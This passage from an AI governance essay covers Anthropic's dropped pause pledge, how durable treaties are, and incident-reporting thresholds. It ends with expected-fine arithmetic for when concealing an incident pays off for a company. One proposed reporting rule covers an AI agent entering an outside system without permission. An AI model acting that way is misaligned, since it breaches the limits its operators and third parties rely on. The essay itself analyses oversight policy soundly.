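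Competition can weaken voluntary commitments, as Anthropic's pledge to pause training shows. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

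There is a defensible reason for the change: if Anthropic paused while an equally capable but less careful competitor carried on, the world might be no safer. But it also means the pledge gave way in a close race, when people would most want it to hold. Nobody outside the company could stop the revision, and no authority could punish it.

Some voluntary commitments have held up better. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access within five weeks of promising it, and OpenAI has partly kept the same promise. Such access, like registration and incident reporting, burdens companies less than a pause would. Voluntary registration and reporting might therefore last longer, at least until a report threatened a product launch.

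Binding rules can disappear too. The American reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's pledge. A president can revoke an order in a day, whereas repealing a statute requires a vote in the legislature. Countries that leave a treaty usually have to do so publicly and after a notice period, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A rule's durability depends on how many people have to agree to change it and how openly they have to do so.

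### Definitions, secrets and staff

Legislators can agree that developers should report serious incidents but disagree about what counts as one. The EU and California judged the same breach differently, and the treaty proposals set compute thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty could avoid some of these disagreements by setting minimum requirements. Every state would require developers to give notice of runs above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP and to report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and each state could require more domestically. Requirements would still differ between countries, but a developer could file the common part once.

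Trade secrets are a manageable obstacle if governments share only the details that identify a model. Military secrets are harder to accommodate. The United States already classifies its benchmark for dangerous cyber skills, and any government that uses frontier models for intelligence or defence will refuse to describe them to foreign inspectors.

Most negotiators would probably exempt military work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the inspections that other members must accept. An exemption makes agreement more likely but leaves a large gap in coverage, particularly where one model serves both civilian and military customers. A treaty could require developers to register the civilian version and report any incident that affects civilians, whether the model was in civilian or military use at the time.

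A binding rule also needs officials who can apply it. Few people can judge whether an agent's behaviour points to a dangerous fault, and developers pay them far more than governments can. Scholefield and colleagues note that many researchers regard evaluation as an immature science, or even an art, so replacements are difficult to train from a manual. Countries could pool their experts or accept each other's tests, which is one argument for the kind of group France wanted. Without that group, France intends to pursue the subject in Europe through its own evaluation institute, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria. Registration needs the least expertise, so a country with a small staff could begin with that.

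### Open weights and slow treaties

Open-weight models weaken any treaty that some countries have not joined. If one of those countries lets its developers openly release a dangerous model, people in every member country can use it.

The best response is to require registration and testing before a model's weights are published, while the developer can still fix a fault or keep the model closed. This works only for developers within the treaty's reach. For the others, the best option may be for governments to prepare during the months it takes open models to catch up with the leading closed ones. If testers find a dangerous capability in a closed model in March, hospitals and banks have until the autumn or later to prepare for an open model with the same capability.

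Treaties are slow compared with AI development, so a compute threshold agreed at the start of the process could be useless by the end. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, until 1992, and entered into force in 1997. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI took about two years to negotiate and opened for signature in 2024, but it exempts national security and lets each state choose how to apply the principles to private companies.

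The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that a treaty can take effect quickly and keep up with new evidence. It took effect within 16 months. Members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through a two-thirds vote, which binds all members without another round of ratification. They also restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI treaty could similarly set permanent duties in its text and let a technical body revise the thresholds. Among the proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review, Miotti and Wasil would have members meet at least once a year to revise thresholds, while Heim and Koessler think a threshold may need revision every couple of months.

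A few companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, as a few now train frontier models, but the comparison is limited because the chemicals gave no country a military advantage and substitutes for them were becoming available.

### What it costs to hide an incident

A duty to report is unlikely to change much if breaking it costs less than complying. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding an incident is:

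0.2 × €600 million = €120 million

The company would compare this with the losses it expects from disclosure, including delayed launches, lost customers and lawsuits. Reporting is cheaper if those losses are €50 million, but if they are €300 million, hiding the incident looks better on these figures alone.

The sum slightly understates the expected cost of concealment, because a company that is caught pays the fine and also suffers the bad publicity. If disclosure costs D, concealment costs 0.2 × (€600 million + D) on average, so it is cheaper only if D is above €150 million.

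American state laws set much lower maximum penalties. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation, on a turnover of 20 billion | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million |
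| Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection | €120 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Disclosure cost above which hiding is cheaper | €150 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Fines publicly known by early December 2026 | None | None | Law not yet in force |

The state fines barely affect the decision for a company of this size. A court could count several violations, but even 80, the number of incidents California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI, would bring at most $80 million in fines. The state laws rely more on reputation and on the risk that a hidden incident will look worse in a later lawsuit.

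The European figure is a maximum, and regulators rarely impose it. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion under European privacy law, a record at the time. The fine was about 1% of the company's turnover, although the law allowed up to 4%. If the Commission likewise fined the developer a quarter of the maximum, the expected cost of hiding an incident would fall to €30 million.

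Raising the chance of detection has the same effect on the expected fine as raising the fine itself. If whistleblowers and better record-keeping raised that chance from 20% to 60%, the expected value of the maximum fine would triple to €360 million. Improving detection may be easier than tripling the fine, which would require legislators to change the law.

Developers may fear losing a market more than any of these fines. If a model earns €500 million a month in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost its developer €1.5 billion in sales, two and a half times the maximum fine. The Commission can order a withdrawal, but that would also take the model away from every European customer, so companies may doubt that it would do so over a late report.
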